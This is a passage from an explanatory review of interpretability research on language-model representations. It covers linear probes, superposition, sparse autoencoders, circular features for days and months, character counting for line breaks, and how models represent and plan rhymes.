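
Both probes are always right because each is orthogonal to the other concept's representation. For example, the dot product of the cat probe and the happy representation is 1 − 1 = 0. Reading "cat" along its own representation vector instead would also pick up "happy" and give 2 for a happy text without any cats.

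For two concepts not to interfere, the inner product of one concept's probe with the other concept's representation has to be zero. Park and colleagues' theorem about steering has the same form, with their steering vector for gender orthogonal to the direction used to read out language. Changing coordinates doesn't affect this inner product, because the changes to the two vectors cancel out. To find out whether rhyme interferes with topic in a model, researchers should therefore compare a probe for one with a representation vector for the other, rather than compare two probes.

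Garg and colleagues show that linear probes can read every concept even when the concepts' representation vectors point in similar directions. Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, one for each concept plus two spares. Each concept's representation is its original vector plus three times the first spare, and its probe is the original vector plus three times the second. Any two representations then have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, while each concept's probe and representation have a cosine of only about 0.1. The probes still work because the two spare vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the original concept vectors.

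A shared component of this kind makes high cosines in real models harder to interpret. Guha found that average cosines between token embeddings ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 in one group of models, and concluded that their embeddings don't use superposition. But a large component shared by every vector raises all the cosines without necessarily making the concepts harder to read.

Limiting the vectors' lengths can force the representations to be orthogonal again. Suppose every representation vector and every probe has a length of at most 1 and the readings are exact. Then *b*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ = 1, which is possible only if *b*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the same vector. The requirement *b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ = 0 therefore becomes *a*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ = 0, so the representations are orthogonal. Garg and colleagues prove that if the errors are small and the lengths are slightly above 1, the angles must still be close to 90°.

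Long probes amplify noise. For two representation vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, an exact probe needs a length of at least 1/sin θ. At 10° this is 5.8, so a small disturbance in the hidden state can change the reading by almost six times as much. Keeping concepts well apart therefore helps a network read them reliably with small weights.

### Why training might produce right angles

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives orthogonality from the task of predicting the next word. In its simplified model, each word is defined by a yes or no value for every concept. A context settles some of these values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open.

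If gender is independent of whether a text is in French, knowing that the text is in French shouldn't change the odds of a female word against a male one. The direction for language among contexts is therefore orthogonal to the direction for gender among output words, as in Park and colleagues' theorem. To conclude that the language and gender directions are also orthogonal among output words, we have to assume that each concept has the same direction among contexts as among output words.

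Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, causes this. In their model, if the context has established that the ruler is a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero. Softmax can only approach zero, and it gets closer as the inner product of the hidden state with *u*(queen) − *u*(king) grows. They prove that for a simplified version of this task, gradient descent turns these two vectors towards each other and aligns the differences for all other pairs of words that differ in gender. The proof assumes that the vectors start orthogonal and equally long, which is approximately true of random vectors in many dimensions.

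In simulations with three to seven concepts, the directions for contexts and for output words had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. In Llama 2 they were much less aligned, though directions for matching concepts were still closer than those for unrelated ones. The simulations are limited evidence about superposition because the main ones had as many dimensions as concepts, so they didn't require it.

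Independence may not be the main cause, because different concepts had nearly orthogonal directions in the simulations even when the concepts depended on one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors become long, so moderate inner products between different concepts give small cosines. In a real model, even random directions would be nearly orthogonal. The theory explains how training could produce right angles, but those in Llama 2 may have other causes.

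### Concepts that occur together

Real concepts are often correlated, and a network can benefit from overlap between them. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, concepts that always occurred together got orthogonal directions when there were enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the network gave them similar directions, and with fewer still, it merged them into one. Concepts that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which allowed the ReLU to remove the interference.

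Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested the same kind of network on real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained the network to compress and restore these lists. Interference can help when words are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so the network gives them overlapping directions, and the presence of one helps it restore the other. In an extreme case, the network could barely restore "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list, but in 81% of the passages containing it, the network did better when the passage's other words were included.

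The overlap was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. If each of 10,000 words needs its own vector of length about 1, the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. A network with 1,000 dimensions that relies on the correlations instead needs a total of only about 1,000. With more dimensions, the directions moved apart again, and the names of the months became nearly orthogonal before the Roman numerals did.

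Small weights favor overlap here but force right angles in Garg and colleagues' proof because the network has to read different combinations of concepts in each case. The proof requires correct readings for every possible combination, including a passage that mentions Christmas but no other word to do with winter. Prieto and colleagues' network only has to do well on combinations that occur in real text, so mistakes on strange ones matter little. Near-orthogonality thus seems most useful for concepts that a model must be able to combine freely.

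Correlations also make the angles more reproducible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* compared networks that differed only in their random starting values.

The 2025 study trained ten networks for each setting and checked whether the same pairs of classes had similar cosines in each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, networks with six classes in two dimensions scored 0.92 when there were correlations across the whole set of classes and 0.18 when there were none. This is the kind of evidence Yao and colleagues ask for. It suggests that the angles between correlated concepts reflect the data, while the angles between uncorrelated concepts are largely due to chance in training.

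### Sparse autoencoders

The networks above had known concepts. In a language model, researchers usually don't know which concepts to look for, and a sparse autoencoder is a way of finding directions without labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active parts. For a hidden state *h*, it computes

*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

The list *z* is much longer than *h*, and its entries are called latents. Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most latents at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common.

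Garg and colleagues call the rows of *U* probe vectors and the columns of *D* representation vectors. In the example with cats, *U* would have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and *D* the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The hidden state (5, 2) gives the latents 3 and 2, and 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) restores (5, 2). A concept can have one direction for writing and another for reading, which resolves a confusion about which set of weights contains its "true" direction.

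Researchers have used this method to extract millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Guha treats this as direct evidence of superposition, because the model has far fewer dimensions. But researchers choose the number of latents before training, so the count alone doesn't measure how many concepts the model has.

According to Shi and colleagues, the method assumes that each concept has a single direction, few concepts are active at once, and the data allow only one plausible set of directions. When these conditions fail, even an autoencoder that reconstructs its input well may split one concept into several latents, mix part of one concept into another's latent, or find different directions each time it is trained.

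Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. This control, similar to the random baselines for probes, is a further reason for caution. Shi and colleagues also describe a comparison in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified the properties the model uses to find a sentence's indirect object. Autoencoders trained on sentences of this type performed nearly as well as directions computed from labels, but those trained on general text did worse on every test, perhaps partly because the researchers had tuned them less.

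Interference also makes it harder to trace how concepts influence one another. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard it as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining the whole model.

A latent that responds to words ending like "night" would be a useful lead on how a model represents rhyme, and researchers could test it by steering. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence, because the autoencoder may have split the rhyme ending among several latents or left it out as too rare to matter for reconstruction. Assuming one direction per concept is also risky. If a model stores a concept as a curve, the autoencoder cuts the curve into separate directions, and no single latent shows the order of the points along it.

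## Concepts that need more than one dimension

The days of the week repeat, so they fit naturally on a circle, where each day is next to both its neighbors. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighboring days at opposite ends. A circle takes up two dimensions, so a model that stores the days this way has no single direction for them. The same may be true of other things that repeat, possibly including the beats in a line of verse.

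Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for concepts of this kind. They call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into simpler parts *a* and *b* in one of two ways:

- The parts are independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). If a place's latitude reveals nothing about its longitude, each can have its own direction.
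- The parts never occur together. A dog has only one breed, so each breed can have its own direction, with all the others at zero.

If no rotation or shift of the axes achieves either split, the feature is irreducible.

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, 51.4° apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second, so the coordinates aren't independent, and no rotation of the axes makes them independent. Splitting off a group of points that lie on a line also achieves little, because no line passes through more than two of the seven points. Real hidden states are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two scores instead of a strict test. One measures how much information the axes share at the best rotation, and the other measures the largest fraction of points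 that fit into a narrow band around a line.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping sparse autoencoder latents whose directions had high cosines with each other, since a sparse autoencoder represents a curve with many overlapping directions. They then plotted the hidden states that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, three of the 30 highest-scoring groups out of 1,000 were for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century, and each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

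### Moving a day around the circle

A circle can appear in a plot even if the model doesn't use it. Engels and colleagues therefore gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too.

They then changed the day inside Mistral and Llama:

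1. Train a linear probe that maps the hidden state at the word "Monday" to Monday's point on a circle.
2. Replace this point with the point for another day, such as Thursday.
3. Replace the rest of the hidden state with its average over all the problems, so that no other copy of "Monday" remains.

A model that reads the day from the circle should now favor "Saturday". In early layers, the change affected the output almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a problem about the other day. When the researchers placed the point at many positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. This is good evidence that later layers read the day from this plane.

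Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating a point around the circle (two-sevenths of the way to add two days). Asked for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 into February. When the researchers took the part of the hidden state that carried the answer to a question about months and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting those in which it oddly answered 114. Inserting the sum of 6 + 8 into a question about months produced "February" about as reliably as the model answers such questions normally.

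The answer was present by layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for it at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25. So the model starts and ends with a circle of months, but calculates with numbers in between. The numbers also lie on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a position because they end in the same digit.

### Counting the characters in a line

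Quantities that don't repeat in a cycle can also form curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions.) In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. But the model receives token numbers instead of characters.

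The model solves the problem in four steps:

1. It estimates how many characters the line has so far. Token embeddings contain information about length, and several attention heads, which are attention units that work in parallel, look back to the last line break. In effect, each head multiplies a number of tokens by the average length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The heads cover different parts of the line, and their sum gives the estimate.
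2. It measures the width of earlier lines in a similar way, at the line breaks.
3. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the width to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write.

To see how the model represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each value from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variation. Removing these dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

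A linear probe also predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, explaining 98.5% of the variation. Even a fit this good doesn't show that a quantity is stored along a single direction.

The curve makes the third step possible, because attention works with inner products. If the count *c* and the width *w* were stored on a line, their inner product would be proportional to *cw*, which grows whenever either number grows and has no peak when the two are close. Suppose instead that each character corresponds to 2° on a circle. The inner product is then

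(cos 2*c*, sin 2*c*) · (cos 2*w*, sin 2*w*) = cos(2*w* − 2*c*),

which is largest when the count equals the width. If a head first rotates the count by 10°, the result is cos(2*w* − 2*c* − 10), which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width. Boundary heads do something similar with the real curve.

A plain circle would be too imprecise for this, because a count five characters from the peak would still give an inner product of 0.985. Twisting the curve through more dimensions makes the similarity fall faster, but it also produces what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, in which the similarity between two counts drops below zero and then rises again as they move apart. Ringing is a form of the interference that superposition causes. A straight line would need very long vectors to keep 150 values distinguishable, but the network rescales its vectors at every layer, which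 removes differences in length.

One boundary head isn't enough either, because it can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Heads with different rotations resolve the ambiguity.

The last step relies on the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lying in almost orthogonal subspaces near the end of the network, where their representations are only moderately curved. If we simplify each to a single axis, the example is at (8, 10), and its inner product with (1, −1) is −2, which is negative because the word doesn't fit. On real text, a flat boundary of this kind separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

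A set of directions can also describe the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55. At any count, two or three of them together approximate the right point on the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

### Circles from word counts

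Models may arrange months in a circle simply because of how often months appear together in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that this depends mainly on the interval between the months, once we allow for how common each month is. January should therefore go with March about as often as June goes with August. In symbols,

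log[*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))] = *C*(interval between *i* and *j*),

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the two months occur near each other. The left side is the association that word2vec's inner products approximate.

A made-up example with four seasons shows why a circle follows. Let these be the inner products:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
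| Summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The principal components come from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table only multiplies by a constant. The constant is 3 for (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1). The remaining eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the same for every season and disappears when we subtract the average. To get the coordinates, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its constant. In the two largest components, spring is at (1.22, 0), summer at (0, 1.22), autumn at (−1.22, 0) and winter at (0, −1.22), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order.

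With twelve months, the coordinates are sines and cosines that complete one, two, three or more cycles per year. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval. For many evenly spaced words, the wave with *n* cycles then has a size proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)),

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the first two components looks like a circle. The faster waves add ripples like those in the character count. Quantities with a beginning and an end, such as years, give an open curve.

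This theory also explains how a linear probe can read a number from a curve. The probe adds waves to approximate a straight line, and its squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components it can use.

The months don't have to appear together to form a circle. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months (without the ambiguous "May") in a circle in the right order. The information comes from other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". Adding a handful of highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the numbers "one" to "seventeen" was not. In the researchers' model, the main waves get stronger with every seasonal word, while removing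 the pairs of months changes only 144 entries in a huge co-occurrence table.

Hierarchies follow from a different symmetry. In Nava and Wyart's model of word trees, such as those of plants and animals, swapping the two branches below any point leaves the statistics unchanged. For regular binary trees, they prove that every principal component can be chosen either to depend only on a word's level in the tree or to contrast the two branches below a single point. The main contrast between broad branches is always at least as large as the contrasts between finer ones.

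Both theories apply strictly to simple word vectors, which are the same in every context. The predicted shapes also appear in large language models, but word counts may not fully explain them. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that the similarities between different models' representations can't be reduced to co-occurrence. Still, if simple statistics can produce a circle, finding one is weak evidence that a model calculates with it. This is consistent with GPT-2's failure on problems about days and months.

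### One curve or many directions?

Irreducible circles are evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but Engels and colleagues reject only its claim that every feature is a single direction. They still expect a hidden state to be a sum of features that are nearly orthogonal to one another, but some of these features have several dimensions. They also accept that a circle is "linear" in the sense that it lies in a plane.

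A defender of single directions can reply that the circle consists of many directions whose strengths are correlated, like the ten latents for the character count. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. They treat a hidden state as a sum of concept directions, each with a positive strength, and note that strong correlations between the strengths can bend the possible hidden states into a curve. Their version of the hypothesis allows curves as well as straight directions.

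They separate the straight parts from the curved ones using the tangent space, the flat space that touches a shape at a point and contains the directions in which one can move without leaving the shape. If the point (0.6, 0.8) lies on a straight line from the origin, one can move only along (0.6, 0.8), so the tangent space contains the point's own vector. If it lies on a circle around the origin, one can move only along (−0.8, 0.6), which is orthogonal to that vector. Projecting a hidden state onto its tangent space should therefore keep the straight parts and remove much of the curved ones.

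This worked almost perfectly in a small network that Mackey and colleagues trained on two tasks at once. One task was to add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 53, and the network stored the numbers on two circles to do this. The other was to reproduce a list of eight values. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the list but reduced accuracy on addition to chance, while keeping only the rest preserved addition but badly damaged the list.

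In language models, they measured how well the tangent and non-tangent parts of the hidden state each revealed the words a model was expected to be processing. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part did better than the full state in five of six tests and equally well in the sixth, which was on poetry. For OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the tangent part did at least as well as the full state on poetry, typos, associations and text in several languages. On arithmetic, the non-tangent part did better than the full state in OLMo, and both parts did worse in Llama. Most of the readable content therefore seems to be straight, but the reading method was linear and may have missed curved content.

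The test can also miss curvature. Engels and colleagues found that their circles vary in intensity as well as angle, so the shape is more like a cone. If the tip of the cone is at the origin, every point can move along its own vector without leaving the shape, so the tangent space contains the vector even though the concept is curved. Local flatness doesn't rule out curvature either, because every smooth curve looks straight from close enough.

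Steering provides better evidence, because straight and curved paths between two points can lead to different outputs. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. Along the curved path, the most likely answer changed in calendar order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors. For months, distances along the curve correlated at 0.89 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.53 for straight-line distances.

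These results favor a curve, but Wurgaft and colleagues intervened close to the output. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) instead moved the same model's hidden states around the circle at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day's position but changed rapidly between days.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day slightly towards its neighbors, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size along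 a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the hidden state moved towards the center of the circle instead of into the gap between them.

The days therefore behave more like seven separate directions, with smaller angles between neighboring days, than like positions on a continuous dial. This result may not hold for continuous quantities.

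Even when a curve exists, a model may need only one direction from it. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. The numbers formed a curve, but the model could compare them using one direction for each. It added the two components together in a plane,

*x* = *v*₁*f*₁(*y*₁) + *v*₂*f*₂(*y*₂),

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are nearly orthogonal directions, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ describe how far each number extends along its direction. Changing these components was enough to change which number the model picked, although it may have other ways to make the comparison.

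This is compatible with the character-counting study because the two tasks are different. A model can find out which of two quantities is larger by subtracting one component from the other, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it checks whether the next word fits. Detecting that two quantities differ by a particular amount requires a response that peaks at that difference, and an inner product can provide one only if the quantities lie on a curve.

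## Rhyme in models trained only on text

"Night" rhymes with "kite" but not with "moon". Rhyme is a relation between two words, so no single word has a position on a "rhyme axis". A claim that a model represents rhyme could mean any of four things:

- The model has a direction for each speech sound, such as the vowel in "night".
- It has a direction for each rhyme ending, such as "-ight".
- It has a feature that is active whenever a text rhymes, whatever the words are.
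- It compares two words in context and works out whether their endings match.

Sounds, endings and rhyming texts can each have a direction, because each is a property of one word or one text. Comparing two words always takes more than reading one number from each and adding the two numbers.

### Why two separate scores can't detect a rhyme

Suppose we give the first word a score *f* and the second word a score *g*, and count the pair as a rhyme if their sum is above a cutoff *c*. The scores must satisfy four inequalities to classify four simple pairs correctly.

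| Pair | Rhyme? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| night, kite | Yes | *f*(night) + *g*(kite) > *c* |
| moon, June | Yes | *f*(moon) + *g*(June) > *c* |
| night, June | No | *f*(night) + *g*(June) < *c* |
| moon, kite | No | *f*(moon) + *g*(kite) < *c* |

If we add the requirements for the two rhymes, *f*(night) + *f*(moon) + *g*(kite) + *g*(June) must be greater than 2*c*. If we add the requirements for the two mismatches, the same sum must be less than 2*c*. They can't both be true, so no such scores exist, even if *f* and *g* are lookup tables for the whole dictionary.

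A linear probe on two word vectors placed side by side adds a separate score for each word, because it computes *w*₁ · *z*₁ + *w*₂ · *z*₂ + *b*. Suppose we number the rhyme endings and count a pair as a rhyme whenever the first word's number is at least as high as the second's. This rule accepts every rhyme and half of the other pairs, so it is right 75% of the time if all endings are equally common and half of the test pairs rhyme. No sum of two scores can do better, since for any two endings it gets at least one of the four ordered pairs wrong. An accuracy of 75% is therefore not evidence that the two endings are being compared. Liao and Shi avoid this limit by probing the hidden state at the end of a whole prompt, where the network may already have combined information from both words.

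To detect a rhyme, a network has to make the representations of the two words interact, for example by multiplying them. If each ending has its own unit vector, orthogonal to the others, the inner product of two words' endings is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Nearly orthogonal vectors also work, because a mismatch then gives a small number that a cutoff can exclude. Attention computes inner products between positions, so it is well suited to this comparison. A feedforward network can also make it once attention has brought both endings to the same position.

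The rhyme component of *Deep-speare* (2018), a system for writing sonnets, processed words letter by letter, turned each word into a vector, and used the cosine between two vectors to determine whether the words rhymed. It had no pronouncing dictionary and learned from the last words of lines in four-line stanzas, on the assumption that each stanza contained some rhymes.

A general language model can write rhymes without representing that two words rhyme. If the final hidden state contains the direction for "-ight", the output layer takes the state's inner product with every unembedding vector, and all words with that ending get higher scores. The model only has to carry the ending from the first line to the position where the rhyme belongs.

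### Directions for speech sounds

The phoneme probe from the first section is evidence that Llama 3.2 1B has directions for sounds. McLaughlin and colleagues took its pronunciations from WikiPron, a collection of phonetic transcriptions. The probe scored 96% with the real embeddings and 42% with random ones. The gap is large, even though 42% is surprisingly high for random embeddings. Random vectors contain no information about unseen words, so a probe that had to name every sound in such a word should score close to zero. Either the probe memorized some of the words or the score gave credit for partly correct answers.

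To find out whether the model uses these directions, the researchers gave it the prompt "Here are a few examples of words that rhyme with leet:" and changed the embedding *z* of "leet" to

*z* + *c*(*p*(new vowel) − *p*(old vowel)),

where each *p* is the probe's weight vector for a vowel. As *c* increased, the predicted words changed from ones with the vowel of "leet" to ones with the vowel of "let". The model therefore draws on something along these directions when it rhymes.

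The intervention was less clean for "store". When the researchers replaced its vowel with that of "let", small values of *c* produced words with an "ee" sound, which was neither the old vowel nor the new one. The same happened with other words that had the vowel of "store". One possible explanation is interference between the model's directions for "ee" and the vowel of "let". People pronounce both with the tongue towards the front of the mouth, so the two directions may overlap, and a step towards one would then also be a step towards the other. McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure the angles between these vowel directions and directions for meaning, so the experiment does not show whether sound and meaning are orthogonal.

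A more serious concern is that a probe could do fairly well by reading letters, because English spelling gives many clues to a word's sounds, such as the "ee" in "leet". Kim and Lee ruled this out for "a" and "an" by testing words such as "hour", but the phoneme probe had no similar test.

Chinese characters provide a stricter test because they generally don't spell out their sounds, although some contain a component that hints at the pronunciation. A Mandarin syllable has an optional opening consonant (the initial), a remainder (the final) and a tone. In *bǎi*, the initial is *b*, the final is *ai* and the tone falls and then rises. The final largely determines what a syllable rhymes with.

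In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states for 2,300 characters with one pronunciation each and tested them on characters kept out of training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes outscored identical probes with shuffled labels by 0.71 for both initials and finals, and by 0.48 for tones. Tone was easy to read from the embeddings, while initials and finals became much easier to read in later layers.

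Ji and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5 7B. They built each direction from pairs of characters that differed in only one feature of pronunciation, such as the initial, and added it while the model was predicting a character with the same initial as a given one. Adding the direction from *j* to *l* made characters starting with *l* more likely. For six such changes, 76% to 85% of the characters that had the new initial and weren't used to build the direction became more likely. Steering worked nearly as well for finals and much less well for tones. Probes scored higher on a related model also trained on audio, but that model was no easier to steer.

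In the same study, models had trouble comparing the tones of two characters, even though probes could read tone information from the models. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that each claimed two characters were pronounced identically. When the characters in the false sentence differed only in tone, text-only Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters chose correctly 51% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, reached 73%, compared with over 90% when only the initial or only the final differed. Ji and colleagues suggest that recognizing one character's tone may be easier than comparing two. But steering tone also had little effect, so the models may instead make little use of the tone information that the probes can read.

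### From sounds to a rhyme ending

To rhyme well, a model has to represent the order of a word's sounds as well as which sounds it contains. "Made" and "dame" contain the same three sounds, but "made" rhymes with "shade" and "dame" with "game". McLaughlin and colleagues' probe detects only which sounds are present, so it can't distinguish the two words.

Hanna and Ameisen found representations that do this in Qwen3 models. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a feedforward layer does to its input. For endings such as "-ayed", the models had one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d", rather than a single feature for the whole ending. To test these features, they weakened them at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the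 new rhyme about 40% of the time, while its ordinary success rate was only about 60%. Also counting words that share just the vowel, such as "craze" and "page", raises these figures to about 60% and 80%.

One vector can also change the whole ending. *What's the plan?* covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the last word of 85 lines for each of ten families of rhyming words, and used the difference between two families' averages as a steering vector. In nearly all models, adding this vector at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. This doesn't show that "-ight" has a direction of its own, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector, even if it combines separate features for vowels and consonants.

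*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that small models have dedicated features for groups of rhyming words because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) describes how researchers find such features. They search for features that promote recognizable English words, look the words up in a pronouncing dictionary, and sort the features by rhyme. In a Gemma model with two billion parameters, this gave 287 features for 98 words in 35 rhyme groups. This method doesn't quite support the claim, because the groups come from the dictionary and many of the features may simply promote individual words.

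Some features also seem to represent rhyming text in general. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen3 that are active at the end of a line of poetry and others that become active shortly before the end. These features don't encode which rhyme is required, but they help the model retrieve that information. When the second line is nearly complete, the features that become active shortly before the end make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picks up the features for the ending.

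### The attention head that carries sound

McLaughlin and colleagues looked for the part of Llama that carries information about sound from one word to another. They ran the rhyming prompt with "clean", for which the model's top answer was "keen", and with "track", for which it was "back". They copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved between "keen" and "back". A score of 1 meant a complete switch. Over many such pairs, one attention head in layer 12 scored 0.48. The next best component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

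This "phoneme mover head" attends from the end of the prompt to the word that needs a rhyme. The researchers compared its output directly with the unembedding vectors to see which tokens it promoted. For "clean", these included a Hindi token pronounced "een", and for "plush", an Arabic token for the sound "sh". English spelling alone can't easily explain these matches, because the tokens are in different scripts.

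They also checked 100 runs by hand, counting the head's output as coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens sounded like the rhyme. The output was coherent in all 55 runs where the model had a correct rhyme among its top ten predictions, but also in 25 runs where it didn't. The head therefore seems to help the model predict a correct rhyme, but its contribution isn't enough on its own.

Two heads in layer 14 attend to the same word as this head, and the model could still rhyme normally as long as any one of the three remained. When the researchers switched off all three, the model stopped answering with whole words and produced pieces such as "l" followed by "ush". Only some of the results were real rhymes. Perhaps the model was falling back on spelling, since copying "ush" from "plush" requires no knowledge of sound.

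Finally, the researchers collected the head's outputs for 5,742 words, found their principal components, and placed the probe's vowel directions in the same space. Phoneticians arrange vowels by how far forward the tongue is and how open the mouth is. The first two components partly reproduced this arrangement, with front vowels at one end, back vowels at the other, and each group ordered roughly by openness. A few vowels were out of place, including the one in "bit". Voiced consonants such as "b" and "d" also differed consistently from their voiceless partners, "p" and "t", along the third component.

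Llama 3.2 1B has something like a vowel chart, which is remarkable for a model trained only on text. But the chart has only about a dozen points, and the researchers picked the components for consonants because they looked least noisy. They report no comparison with the patterns that random directions would produce. The findings also come from a single small model, and the researchers show the vowel swaps as individual examples instead of giving a success rate over many words.

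### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

Writing a rhyming couplet is harder than supplying a rhyming word, because the second line has to make sense and end in a rhyme. A model could improvise, writing the line word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise but found evidence that it planned.

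Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it arrived at "rabbit", the researchers built a replacement for the model's feedforward layers with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any time. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for rhyming with "it" and similar endings. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these rhyme features activated other features for "rabbit" and "habit".

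Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a line that led naturally to "habit".
- They suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.
- They added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

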